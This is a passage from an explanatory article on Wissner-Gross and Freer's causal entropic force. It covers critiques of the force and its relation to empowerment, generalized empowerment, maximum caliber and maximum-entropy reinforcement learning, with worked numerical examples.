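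Their derivation, however, seems to use another kind of wall. It effectively deletes any path that leaves the allowed region by giving it zero probability. If the walker's two-step paths off the left edge are deleted in the same way, the remaining paths contribute 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39 nats from sites 0, 1 and 2, the same values as when site 0 forces a move right. That produces a force, but the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, and a particle that bounces off a wall does not have its path deleted. Kappen notes that with absorbing walls the reported behaviour would come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. This would reasonably explain the particle in a box, whose movement to the centre Wissner-Gross and Freer themselves attribute to the boundaries. It is harder to apply to the pole, which is no farther from a wall when upright than when hanging.

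Kappen also concedes that his calculation no longer applies if part of the system is hidden. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the particle or the pole, and notes that the 2013 paper never mentions a need for partial observation. The paper measures path diversity over all of the system's coordinates, which counts against this explanation even for the puzzles. But leaving out momentum is a kind of partial observation, and the folding example shows that this omission could be enough to produce a force in the box.

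### What the simulations may have measured

If the defined entropy is flat, something else must be moving the simulated objects, and the obvious candidate is the method of estimating the force from sampled walks. The walker that can stay at site 0 provides a test, because its path entropy is 1.39 nats at every site. From site 1 it has four equally likely two-step walks, 1-0-0, 1-0-1, 1-2-1 and 1-2-3. The squared radius of gyration is 2/9 for each of the first three and 2/3 for the last. Multiplying each walk's first kick (−1 or +1) by the logarithm of its squared radius of gyration and averaging the results gives ¼ ln 3, or about 0.27. The estimator therefore produces a push away from the wall at site 1, even though the entropy has no gradient there. From site 2 the same calculation gives zero.

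Hornischer and colleagues use this estimator with noise of constant strength and sampled walks that bounce elastically off other agents. Kappen's argument therefore applies to the entropy in their equations, and the forces between their agents probably come from the radius of gyration. The same explanation is the most likely one for the particle in a box in the 2013 paper, but the main text doesn't specify whether the volume fractions depend on positions alone or on momenta as well. The simulations may well have behaved as reported. If so, they are evidence for a rule that favours states from which sampled motion spreads widely, and that spread is a different quantity from the entropy in the paper's title.

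Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply to Kappen.

Canessa (2013) disputes the paper's originality in another comment, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*. He argues that he published the paper's main relations in 2004 for a simpler model, in which moving, non-interacting particles form an elastic body. He sets four formulas from each paper side by side, and the algebra is similar. Some similarity is expected, because differentiating −Σ p ln p with respect to position gives a sum of terms of the form (∂p/∂x) ln p. Canessa's probabilities are for the states of a system, and his formulas contain neither future paths nor a horizon. His priority claim is therefore fair for the general form of the force, but not for its application to futures.

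### Does the second law imply such a force?

Wissner-Gross and Freer present the force as an extension of nature's existing bias toward the greatest immediate entropy production. They do not derive this extension from the laws of motion or from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of a closed system does not decrease. They show that a gradient of causal path entropy can always be defined and, in their words, "treated as a real microscopic force". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) distinguished causal path entropy from the entropy of the second law and described the force's existence as the two researchers' proposal.

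A simulated rubber band contracts even if the program only jostles its links at random. The entropic force is a summary of that motion, so nobody needs to add it to the equations. By contrast, a particle jostled at random only diffuses, so Wissner-Gross and Freer had to add the causal entropic force as an extra term to move it to the centre.

Ordinary entropic forces can also organize simple agents. In *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), agents that predict nothing follow random local rules, with a limit on how many neighbours each can bond with. They join into a large, polymer-like structure, and an attractive entropic force emerges from their arrangement. Hornischer and colleagues note that if the random walks in their own model were real chains that could not cross, the agents would repel each other like star-shaped polymers. Because the walks are hypothetical, the agents behave very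 differently as a group.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* made a related objection. The statistics behind thermodynamics work like a ratchet, so entropy tends to rise and eventually reaches its maximum, which the commenter considered very different from a local search for the situation with the most entropy.

### Path entropy and entropy production

The step from entropy production to path entropy is also doubtful, because these are different quantities and maximizing one does not generally maximize the other. For a steady random process, entropy production measures how much more likely paths are than the same paths run backwards. A walker on a ring that moves clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability has a path entropy of 0.69 nats per step, the highest possible for two choices, but its entropy production is zero because every path is as likely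 as its reverse. If the walker instead goes clockwise 90% of the time, its path entropy falls to 0.33 nats per step while its entropy production rises to 1.76, in units of Boltzmann's constant.

There is a well-known attempt to connect them. Dewar (2002), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, used a method of inference that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had developed. Dewar considered all the probability distributions over microscopic paths that fit a system's known constraints, such as the sunlight entering an atmosphere and the conservation of energy, and chose the one with the highest path entropy. Apart from terms for the two ends of a path, its probability in this distribution is proportional to

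exp(τσ/2k_B),

where σ is the average rate at which the path produces entropy over a time τ. Reversing a path changes the sign of σ, so a path that produces an entropy of 10k_B is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. By maximizing again over the quantities he had temporarily held fixed, Dewar concluded that steady states should have the greatest entropy production that their constraints allow. As support, he cited studies of heat transport in the Earth's atmosphere and oceans, the climates of Mars and Titan, crystal growth and bacterial metabolism.

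Other physicists have disputed Dewar's derivation. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, argued that near equilibrium Dewar's first argument leads to minimum entropy production, and that a later version holds only when flows are proportional to the forces driving them. *Comment on an information theoretic approach to the study of non-equilibrium steady states* (2010) finds a fundamental problem in the analysis behind both versions. It also describes Grinstein and Linsker's earlier finding that Dewar had used two approximations outside their range of validity. If these critics are right, the 2013 paper starts from a principle that lacks a secure proof.

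Even if Dewar's derivation were sound, it would not imply a causal entropic force. Dewar varies the probability distribution and asks which one an observer should adopt. Wissner-Gross and Freer take the distribution from the system's dynamics, vary the starting state, and add a force that pushes the system toward states with higher entropy. Dewar's method adds no such force to the equations of motion. When a prediction is wrong, he concludes that the observer has overlooked a constraint.

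*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the causal entropic principle as a statement about an observer's knowledge. An observer who knows nothing about which future path an agent will take gives every available path the same probability, and these probabilities yield a prediction of the agent's next move. For example, if site 0 forces a move right, a walker at site 1 has three possible two-step paths, and two of them begin with a step to the right. The observer would therefore expect a step to the right with probability 2/3, though no force acts on the walker. But if the walker chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin, the correct probability is 1/2. Assuming that all paths are equally likely gives good predictions only for agents whose behaviour happens to match that assumption.

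### Energy, and information about the future

A force that lifts a pole does work, and something has to supply the energy. A contracting rubber band can lift a weight by drawing heat from its surroundings. The surroundings lose entropy, and the band's own increase in entropy makes up for it. Lifting the 100-gram weight of the earlier example to the top of its pole takes about 2 joules. If that energy came from heat at 300 kelvin, the surroundings would lose about 0.0067 joules per kelvin of entropy (2/300), or about 5 × 10²⁰ times Boltzmann's constant. The second law requires entropy to rise by at least that much somewhere else. A rise in causal path entropy doesn't count, because causal path entropy measures uncertainty about what might happen later and is not part of the system's present thermodynamic entropy.

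Wissner-Gross and Freer describe adaptive behaviour as a process in open systems, which can take in energy from outside. The mechanical model in their main text has a heat reservoir but no fuel, and the causal path temperature, which sets the strength of the force, is a free parameter. A real cart would need a motor and a battery to produce the force.

Producing this force would also require information, because the force on a particle in a box depends on walls that the particle has not yet touched. The present arrangement of particle and walls already determines the probabilities of all the paths, so the future doesn't have to act on the present. But some physical process has to carry information about a distant wall to the particle and turn it into a push. In a computer simulation, the program does this by sampling futures, but a particle in a real box has no such process.

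Animals and machines can use a model of their surroundings to evaluate possible futures. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) describes biological agents as determining their behaviour partly by calculating the outcomes of alternative actions, using information physically present in the agent now. Such calculation requires energy from a low-entropy source. According to *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020), an agent's sensors, actuators and memory cannot work reliably without such a source, which the agent also needs to reset its memory. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a mechanism that converts free energy (energy available to do work) into information. An agent that picks one of N alternatives generates log₂ N bits, and the paper derives a thermodynamic limit on how much information agency can produce.

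Later models in this family mostly put the prediction inside the agent. Hornischer and colleagues call the record of an agent's hypothetical walks a cognitive map. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, call causal entropic forces "hypothetical" and give each of their agents a predictive model, which the agent recalculates at every time step. Wissner-Gross and Freer also think that estimating the force from a learned model could help an agent survive. They compare agents competing to "consume future histories" in this way to biological replicators competing for material resources. On this account, the force is a rule that natural selection or an engineer might build into an agent with its own energy supply, and the second law gives no reason to expect it anywhere else.

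## How does path entropy differ from empowerment?

Empowerment is an older rule that an engineer could build into an agent instead. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), eight years before Wissner-Gross and Freer published their force. Both rules have been used to balance a pole on a cart in simulation. The main difference is that path entropy includes in full the variety that the agent doesn't control, while empowerment subtracts it.

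### A score for any kind of body

Klyubin and colleagues wanted an alternative to utility functions, the scores an artificial system uses to rank situations, because designers had to write and adjust a new one by hand for every system and task. In a second paper from 2005, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, they argued that evolution has a similar problem, because populations are often small and death seems to provide too little feedback for a species to learn what to do in every situation. They therefore looked for a score that an individual could calculate from its immediate surroundings and that would take the same form for every species.

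The mobility of Othello players suggested counting the available actions, but an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if it perceives the same outcome after all of them. It is also unclear when two results are the same. Turning a page with the left or right hand exposes the same text, yet the two movements feel different. Klyubin and colleagues resolved this by counting only differences that the agent's own sensors register. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment unless the patient perceives some effect.

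The general idea of keeping options open was not new. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) quotes a rule of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". It also cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random outcomes or no effect. This gives a psychological reason for treating randomness as a loss of options.

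### Definition and calculation

The n-step empowerment of a state r is

E(r) = max I(Aⁿ; S | r), with the maximum over all distributions p(aⁿ).

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, and S is what its sensors read after the last of them. The formula gives the capacity of the channel from actions to sensor readings. This channel is like the one from the light switch to the lamp, with the agent's body and surroundings as the wiring. A barometer's needle carries information about rain, but moving the needle doesn't cause rain. The channel has to be causal, so the probabilities in the formula must describe what happens when the agent sets its actions freely.

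Most calculations are "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues describe an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which reacting to sensor readings along the way increases empowerment, though they expect little difference in most scenarios. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its present state. On an endless grid, an agent with four reliable moves has 2 bits of one-step empowerment if it knows where it is, but zero if it has no idea, because it then cannot predict its final position from its action. To make decisions, an agent needs the version of empowerment that distinguishes between starting states, which Chen and Prokopenko call "context-dependent".

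With noise, finding the maximum takes an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions (or action sequences). For each action a it then calculates how far the action's outcomes stand out from the average outcomes under the current probabilities:

d(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)].

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It repeats these steps until the average of d(a) stops changing, at which point that average is the empowerment.

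Suppose action A always turns a lamp on, B always turns it off, and C does either with equal probability. If the three actions start equally likely, p(on) is 1/2, so d is 1 bit for A and B and zero for C, and the average is 0.67 bits. The multipliers 2, 2 and 1 give new probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raise the average to 0.8 bits. The next two rounds give 0.89 and 0.94 bits. The average approaches 1 bit as the probability of C goes to zero, so C contributes nothing to this agent's empowerment.

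The probabilities that achieve the maximum do not describe how the agent actually behaves. To act on empowerment, an agent usually chooses its actions greedily. For each available action, it predicts the next state and calculates that state's empowerment. It then takes the action with the highest expected empowerment and repeats the procedure at the next step.

Klyubin and colleagues tried this in 2008 on a simulated cart and pole. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For each state, they considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment fell abruptly to zero because the pole would fall whatever the cart did. The greedy controller kept the pole upright, although empowerment was up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole leaned to one side while swinging quickly back. The controller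 could not reach those states. It also could not recover a pole that had tipped too far, whereas the cart in the 2013 simulation raised a hanging one.

### What empowerment subtracts

Because mutual information is symmetric, empowerment can be written in terms of the agent's future:

I = H(future) − H(future given actions).

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the two parts of this formula as the variety of the outcomes and their controllability. Path entropy includes only the variety. Four one-step situations show the effect of leaving out controllability. In each, the agent picks its action with equal probabilities, which also happens to achieve the channel capacity.

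| Situation | Entropy of the outcome | Empowerment | Reachable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action with eight equally likely outcomes | 3 bits | 0 bits | 8 |
| Four actions, each with its own certain outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 |
| Four actions, each with its own two equally likely outcomes | 3 bits | 2 bits | 8 |
| Four actions with one shared outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

If the only available action leads to eight equally likely outcomes, knowing the action doesn't help predict the outcome, so empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If each of four actions leads to its own pair of equally likely outcomes, knowing the action narrows eight possibilities to two. One bit of uncertainty remains, so empowerment is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

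Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. In the first, a machine throws it out of one of eight exits at random. In the second, it can choose any of four doors. An agent that maximizes outcome entropy enters the first room, where the entropy is 3 bits rather than 2. An agent that maximizes empowerment enters the second, where its empowerment is 2 bits rather than 0. Both agents would prefer four working doors to four doors that all lead back to the same spot.

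Path entropy and empowerment rank states the same way if the uncontrolled part, H(future given actions), is the same in every state and the assumed policy comes close to the best distribution of actions. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mobile robots, gives a continuous example of the first condition by adding a small Gaussian error with standard deviation ε to an otherwise deterministic outcome. The error contributes an entropy of ln(ε√(2πe)) in every state, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged. A deterministic agent is therefore most empowered in the states where its choice of action can give the next state the greatest entropy.

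The second condition can fail even without noise. In the corner of the three-by-three board, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, its next square has an entropy of 1.37 bits. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because it could choose action probabilities that make the three reachable squares equally likely.

Unlike the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed, empowerment doesn't vanish in a fully deterministic world, because the variety of futures it measures comes from the agent's possible choices rather than from random disturbances.

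The two ideas become more similar if the random kicks count as the actions of an imaginary agent. This is a natural reading of the 2013 simulations, where the heat reservoir and the force act on exactly the same coordinates. The kicks would then determine the path, so the agent would control all the variety among paths. Salge and colleagues also saw a similarity. They called Wissner-Gross and Freer's mechanism a simpler and less specific "proto-empowerment" that might emerge from physics alone, if someone could derive the principle of maximum entropy production from first principles. They considered existing attempts at that derivation unsuccessful.

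### Whole paths and end points

Path entropy and empowerment also differ even when there is no uncontrolled variety, because path entropy covers every step along the way, while ordinary empowerment depends only on what the agent observes at the end.

In their first experiment, from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid where it could move in four directions or stay put. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, which is 61 squares in five steps. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. When they added a box that the agent could see and push, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now produce roughly 221 combinations of its own final position and the box's. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment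 slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, because it blocked the way to a few squares.

When an agent moves at random on the same grid, each of its five actions leads to a different next state, whether or not it is beside the pushable box. Each step therefore adds log₂ 5 bits of path entropy, and five steps add 11.61 bits from any starting square. Pushing the box increases the number of final arrangements but not the number of paths, so path entropy gives the agent no reason to approach the box.

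Wissner-Gross and Freer explained the tool puzzle by the extra motion that becomes possible once the trapped disk is loose. On this grid, at least, that kind of explanation works for empowerment but not for path entropy.

The flatness has the same cause as the flatness Kappen found in the 2013 paper, where every kick leaves its own trace in the path. Salge and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for empowerment. An agent that could sense every action it had taken could tell all its action sequences apart, so in every state its empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of sequences. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who knew everything and could do anything, and who had to act through limited human fighters in the Trojan War to find something meaningful to do.

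Empowerment normally avoids this because the agent reads only its final state, with limited precision. But someone has to choose what the agent reads and how precisely. For the 2008 cart and pole, the experimenters chose to observe the pole's angle, ignore the cart's position and use 101 bins. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires anyone who compares the empowerment of different systems to state the resolution or noise model and keep it fixed. Empowerment and the 2013 force both depend on designers' choices, but on different ones.

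### Counting reachable states

A simpler measure is the number of distinct states an agent can reach within its horizon. In a deterministic world with discrete states, this number gives the same information as empowerment. The actions fully determine the final state, so empowerment is the highest entropy that state can have, which is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). Squares with high ten-step empowerment also tend to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local count can indicate something about where a square sits in the whole maze. This isn't guaranteed, because empowerment gives an agent no indication of a pushable box beyond its horizon.

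When outcomes are noisy, the number of reachable states can differ greatly from both entropy and empowerment, because the count ignores how likely each outcome is and whether the agent controls it. Suppose a state offers a single action, which changes nothing 99.9% of the time and otherwise leads to one of a thousand other states at random. The count is 1,001, which would correspond to almost 10 bits in a deterministic world, but the entropy of the outcome is only 0.02 bits and empowerment is zero. Future state maximization, a family of rules in which agents keep as many distinct states as possible within reach, relies on such counts. In continuous space, it also needs a rule for when two states count as distinct. None of the three measures depends on how useful the outcomes are, unlike Turner and colleagues' POWER, which averages a state's optimal value over many possible reward functions.

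### A family of sensitivities

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) gives a single formula that covers both empowerment and a relative of the causal entropic force. The paper considers weak agents, which can only nudge a system that mostly follows its own dynamics. The problem would be trivial for a strong agent because it could force the system into any state it can control.

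The method first traces where the system would go if the agent did nothing. It then calculates how a small action at one moment would shift the state at each later moment. The immediate shift depends on how the action enters the system, and the system's own dynamics stretch or shrink it at every further step. Multiplying these effects together gives the sensitivity of one later state to one action. The sensitivities for all the actions and all the later states form a table of numbers, the sensitivity matrix F, and for small actions

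change in states = F × actions + noise.

If the noise is Gaussian, this is a standard channel from communications engineering with a known capacity:

C = max ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ are not negative and add up to P.

Each ρᵢ comes from the matrix F and measures how strongly one independent combination of actions affects the later states. P is the total power available to the agent, and σᵢ is the amount it allocates to combination i. Engineers call the best allocation "water-filling" because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The most effective combination corresponds to the deepest part, which fills first. With ρ values of 4 and 1 and a total power of 0.5, all the power goes to the first combination, and the capacity is 0.55 nats. With a total power of 2, the combinations receive 1.375 and 0.625, and the capacity is 1.18 nats.

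Tiomkin and colleagues call the result generalized empowerment. It has three adjustable durations: how long the agent acts, how long it waits before observing, and how long it observes. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state. If it acts once and observes much later, the formula gives what they call a controlled Lyapunov exponent. A Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and the controlled version includes only separations that the agent can start. If the agent acts once and then observes the entire trajectory, the result is the "kicked" causal entropic force.

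The kicked force measures how much information the later trajectory carries about the first action and discards any variability that the agent did not cause, so despite its name it does not use the 2013 quantity. Tiomkin and colleagues say that maximizing it means seeking susceptibility to the agent's action, not the entropy of trajectories. For the single action with eight random outcomes, the kicked version is zero, like empowerment, while path entropy is 3 bits. Their formula therefore generalizes empowerment, but it covers the causal entropic force only after a change that removes that force's main difference from empowerment.

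The kicked version also differs from ordinary empowerment. Suppose an agent is locked in for one step, after which four doors open. Its first action changes nothing, so the kicked measure is zero. Its two-step empowerment is 2 bits, because it can choose a door at the second step.

### The pendulum test

Tiomkin and colleagues compared the three variants on a pendulum that started hanging straight down. The agent could apply a torque of at most 1 newton-metre, so it had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build energy. With each variant, the agent used a half-second horizon and greedily chose torques to increase that variant's score. The pendulum reached upright after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment, and about 10 seconds with the controlled Lyapunov exponent and with the kicked force. Very small torques then kept it there. At the start, the pendulum could not get near the top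 within half a second, but the local slope of the score was enough to guide the swing. With ordinary empowerment, the same method also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart.

The three-second difference comes from one pendulum with one set of parameters, so it is weak evidence that any variant is better than the others. The more useful finding is that all three succeeded without counting uncontrolled variability. They could do this because a pendulum is more sensitive to a push when it is upright. If a light one-metre pole with a weight at its tip gets the same small push when upright and when hanging, then half a second later the push has moved the upright pole about 2.3 times as far, because gravity amplifies the push at the top and works against it at the bottom. Wissner-Gross and Freer also describe sensitivity in their informal account of their own cart and pole.

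The pendulum's dynamics amplify random torques just as they amplify the agent's torques, so both noise and signal grow near the top. If a single push were the only signal and a random push at the same moment were the only noise, the amplification would cancel out and the upright position would have no advantage. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore consider it essential to add a fixed amount of observation noise at the end, which the dynamics do not amplify. This noise serves the same purpose as the bins in the 2008 cart-and-pole experiment.

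### Horizon, cost and the agent's model

Both path entropy and empowerment depend on a horizon, but long horizons affect them differently. On the three-by-three board without its pit, an agent can get from any square to any other in four steps. For horizons of four steps or more, its empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, on every square, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. The path entropy of a random walker keeps growing with the horizon and stays higher at the centre than at the corners, with the difference settling at about 1.63 bits. Empowerment can also fail to distinguish between positions when the horizon is very short. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field.

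Path entropy is easier to calculate than empowerment when the states are discrete and the process is Markov, because it is then a sum of step entropies. A program can work backwards from the horizon, so doubling the horizon only doubles the work. Empowerment doesn't add up over steps in this way. On the endless grid it is 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five, far less than five times as much, because many action sequences end on the same square. With noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to include every action sequence, and five actions over ten steps give 9.8 million sequences.

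Researchers have found several ways to reduce this computation. Besides the Gaussian channel, they can use "impoverished" empowerment, which keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their end points. For deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues sample action sequences at random and count the different states they reach. This estimate tends to miss states that few sequences reach. For example, 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing a state that 1% of random sequences lead to.

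An additive substitute for empowerment would avoid the problem. Kiefer points out that the maximum occupancy principle can approximate empowerment by rewarding action entropy and penalizing transition entropy. The four situations in the table show how rough this approximation can be. With equal weights, four actions that all lead to the same outcome score 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the same as four actions that each lead to a different outcome. The score accounts for noise but not for whether the agent's choices affect the outcome.

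An agent that calculates any of these quantities needs a model of what its actions do. Path entropy also requires an assumption about future behaviour, and empowerment requires a description of the sensors. Errors in the model can have opposite effects on agents that maximize path entropy and agents that maximize empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that has barely explored a region and mistakes its ignorance for noise. If it maximizes empowerment, it will avoid the region, although exploring might reveal that its actions have reliable effects there. An agent that maximizes path entropy would head for the region because its model predicts a wide range of futures there, even though the region may be orderly.

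## How does it relate to maximum caliber and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning?

Long before "Causal Entropic Forces" appeared in 2013, physicists were maximizing path entropy as a rule for observers, called maximum caliber, to avoid assuming more than their evidence supported. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a related quantity to an agent's reward as a bonus. The equations are similar, but the success of maximum caliber isn't evidence that systems seek out diverse futures. The same formula measures both an observer's uncertainty and the real variety of futures. An agent confuses the two if it heads for an unexplored region because its model predicts many futures there.

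### Maximum caliber

Dewar borrowed his method of inference from E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that statistical physics is a way of drawing conclusions from incomplete data. An observer should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the data, since any other would add information that the observer doesn't have. In 1980 Jaynes gave the name "maximum caliber" to the same rule applied to paths. According to *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), the name loosely refers to the bore of a gun.

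Their illustration is traffic from New York to Chicago, where an observer tries to infer how many cars use each road from a single overall average. Suppose three routes take 12, 14 and 16 hours, and the average trip takes 13 hours. Many distributions fit that average. The one with the highest entropy puts 61.6% of the cars on the fastest route, 26.8% on the next and 11.6% on the slowest.

To find such a distribution in general, let path i have probability pᵢ and a value Fᵢ of some quantity whose average F̄ the observer knows. The observer maximizes

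−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + λ(Σ pᵢFᵢ − F̄) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1),

where λ and μ are Lagrange multipliers, numbers adjusted until the average is right and the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives −ln pᵢ − 1 + λFᵢ + μ = 0, and therefore

pᵢ = exp(λFᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(λFⱼ).

For the three roads, λ is about −0.42 per hour, so a route that takes two hours longer than another gets 43% as much traffic. *Maximum Caliber* (Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version that starts from a prior distribution q, which might reflect a belief that one road is wider than the others. The observer maximizes the relative entropy −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), and the answer becomes pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λFᵢ)/Z.

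In 1967, Filyukov and Karpov made calculations over paths manageable by dividing time into discrete steps. Jaynes later thought that calculations over continuous paths might have to wait for "the computers of the next century". As Dixit and colleagues describe, maximum caliber predicts a Gaussian distribution for the number of particles that diffuse through a small channel, which matches experiments. It also predicts that Fick's law, which relates the average flow to the difference in concentration, holds even for a few molecules. In tests on simulated gene circuits, it recovered the underlying rates from noisy records of protein numbers.

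### Why accurate inference is no evidence of a drive

Some physicists resisted Jaynes's reasoning because they did not see what an observer's ignorance had to do with matter. George Uhlenbeck objected that ignorance differs from person to person, while anyone with a thermometer and a calorimeter can measure entropy. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a different justification for maximizing entropy. They required a method of inference to give a single answer that is the same in any coordinate system, and to keep independent systems independent. New data about only one group of outcomes also had to leave the relative probabilities within any other group unchanged. They proved that maximizing relative entropy meets these requirements and that any other method that does so gives the same results. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, though Pressé and colleagues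 note that it has critics too.

Maximum caliber doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do. Pachter, Yang and Dill (2023), in *The foundations of statistical physics*, conclude that maximum entropy is a method of inference, not a law of physics. The user supplies the possible states, the prior and the constraints, and has to find a better model if the prediction fails. Dixit and colleagues take the same view of maximum caliber.

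In the road example, traffic could spread over three routes even if no driver ever changed route. The spread would then reflect only the observer's ignorance of who goes where, so it isn't evidence that drivers enjoy variety. Diffusing molecules are an even clearer case, because maximum caliber predicts their fluctuations well although nothing steers them toward places with more possible futures.

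Squartini, Ser-Giacomi and colleagues (2018), in *Information Recovery In Behavioral Networks*, move from inference to a claim about what systems maximize. They estimate hidden flows from totals, including 16 flows on a computer network at Bell Labs from 7 measured volumes, and the number of times 548 households bought bacon and eggs on four shopping trips. Their estimates were mostly good. They justify the method by citing Wissner-Gross and Freer and arguing that agents adapt to maximize the diversity of their accessible paths. But a network's routing rules determine where data go, whether or not this increases diversity, and Shore and Johnson's argument would support the estimates just as well without any such tendency. An alternative formula based on likelihood also did somewhat better than Shannon entropy on both data sets, which is hard to explain if these systems were maximizing Shannon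 entropy.

### Adding a reward

The same mathematics describes an agent if the quantity with a fixed average is its reward. Write R for the total reward along a path and α for 1/λ. Among all path distributions with a given expected reward, the one with the highest entropy is

p(path) = exp(R(path)/α)/Z.

This is also the best choice for an agent that can pick any distribution over paths and wants to maximize

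expected reward + α × path entropy.

Here α is the amount of reward that the agent would give up for one more nat of path entropy. An observer adjusts α until the average reward matches the data, while a designer chooses α, which then determines the average reward. With a very large α the agent takes all paths about equally often, and with a very small α it almost always takes the most rewarding path.

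A fork in a road shows how this differs from following a causal entropic force. Turning left leads to a single path, while turning right leads to a second junction where three paths begin. Only the agent's choices are random, and there is no reward yet.

| How the agent chooses | Probability of turning right | Entropy of the path it takes |
|---|---|---|
| At random at each junction | 50% | 1.79 bits |
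| So that its own path entropy is as high as possible | 75% | 2.00 bits |
| Always toward higher path entropy, then at random | 100% | 1.58 bits |

The random walker takes the left path with probability 1/2 and each of the three paths on the right with probability 1/6. To reach the maximum path entropy of 2 bits, an agent has to make all four paths equally likely, so it turns right with probability 3/4. An agent that greedily climbs path entropy always turns right, because the path entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, after a right turn and zero after a left turn.

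The greedy agent's behaviour is therefore less varied than the random walker's, because it gives up the left path to reach a place with many futures. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its own behaviour still turns left a quarter of the time, because the left path is one of the futures that make up the total. Wissner-Gross and Freer's force works like the greedy rule. It pushes a system toward higher path entropy, but the calculation leaves out the variety that the push removes.

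Now put a reward r on the left path. For the agent that weighs reward against path entropy, the left path has a weight of exp(r/α) and each of the other three has a weight of 1, so

probability of turning left = exp(r/α)/(exp(r/α) + 3).

The agent is more likely than not to turn left once r exceeds α ln 3, or about 1.1α. With a reward of 2, it turns left 71% of the time if α is 1, but only 35% of the time if α is 4.

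### Learning with an entropy bonus

In most tasks there are far too many paths to list. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes the same trade-off one step at a time, by looking for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))].

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent receives at each step t the reward for its action aₜ in state sₜ, plus α times the entropy of its action distribution in that state. Brian Ziebart developed much of the theory in his 2010 doctoral thesis and used it to predict purposeful human behaviour, such as drivers' choices of route. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, turned the theory into a widely used method for training neural networks to control simulated robots.

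The solution comes from a "soft" version of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for working out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

Q is the value of taking an action, including everything expected afterwards, and V is the value of being in a state. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V is the largest Q. In the soft version, a state with n equally good actions is worth α ln n more than a state with only one of them, so having alternatives is valuable even if none of them is better. As α shrinks to zero, the soft equation becomes the ordinary one.

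At the fork without a reward, with α = 1 and no discounting, the value is 0 after a left turn and ln 3 after a right turn. The value at the start is therefore ln(1 + 3), or 1.39 nats, which is the 2 bits in the table. The policy turns right with probability 3/4. This calculation works backwards one junction at a time, so it finds the path distribution with the highest entropy without listing the paths. Discounting reduces the second junction's effect on the first turn. With γ = 0.5, the agent turns right 63% of the time, closer to the random walker's 50%.

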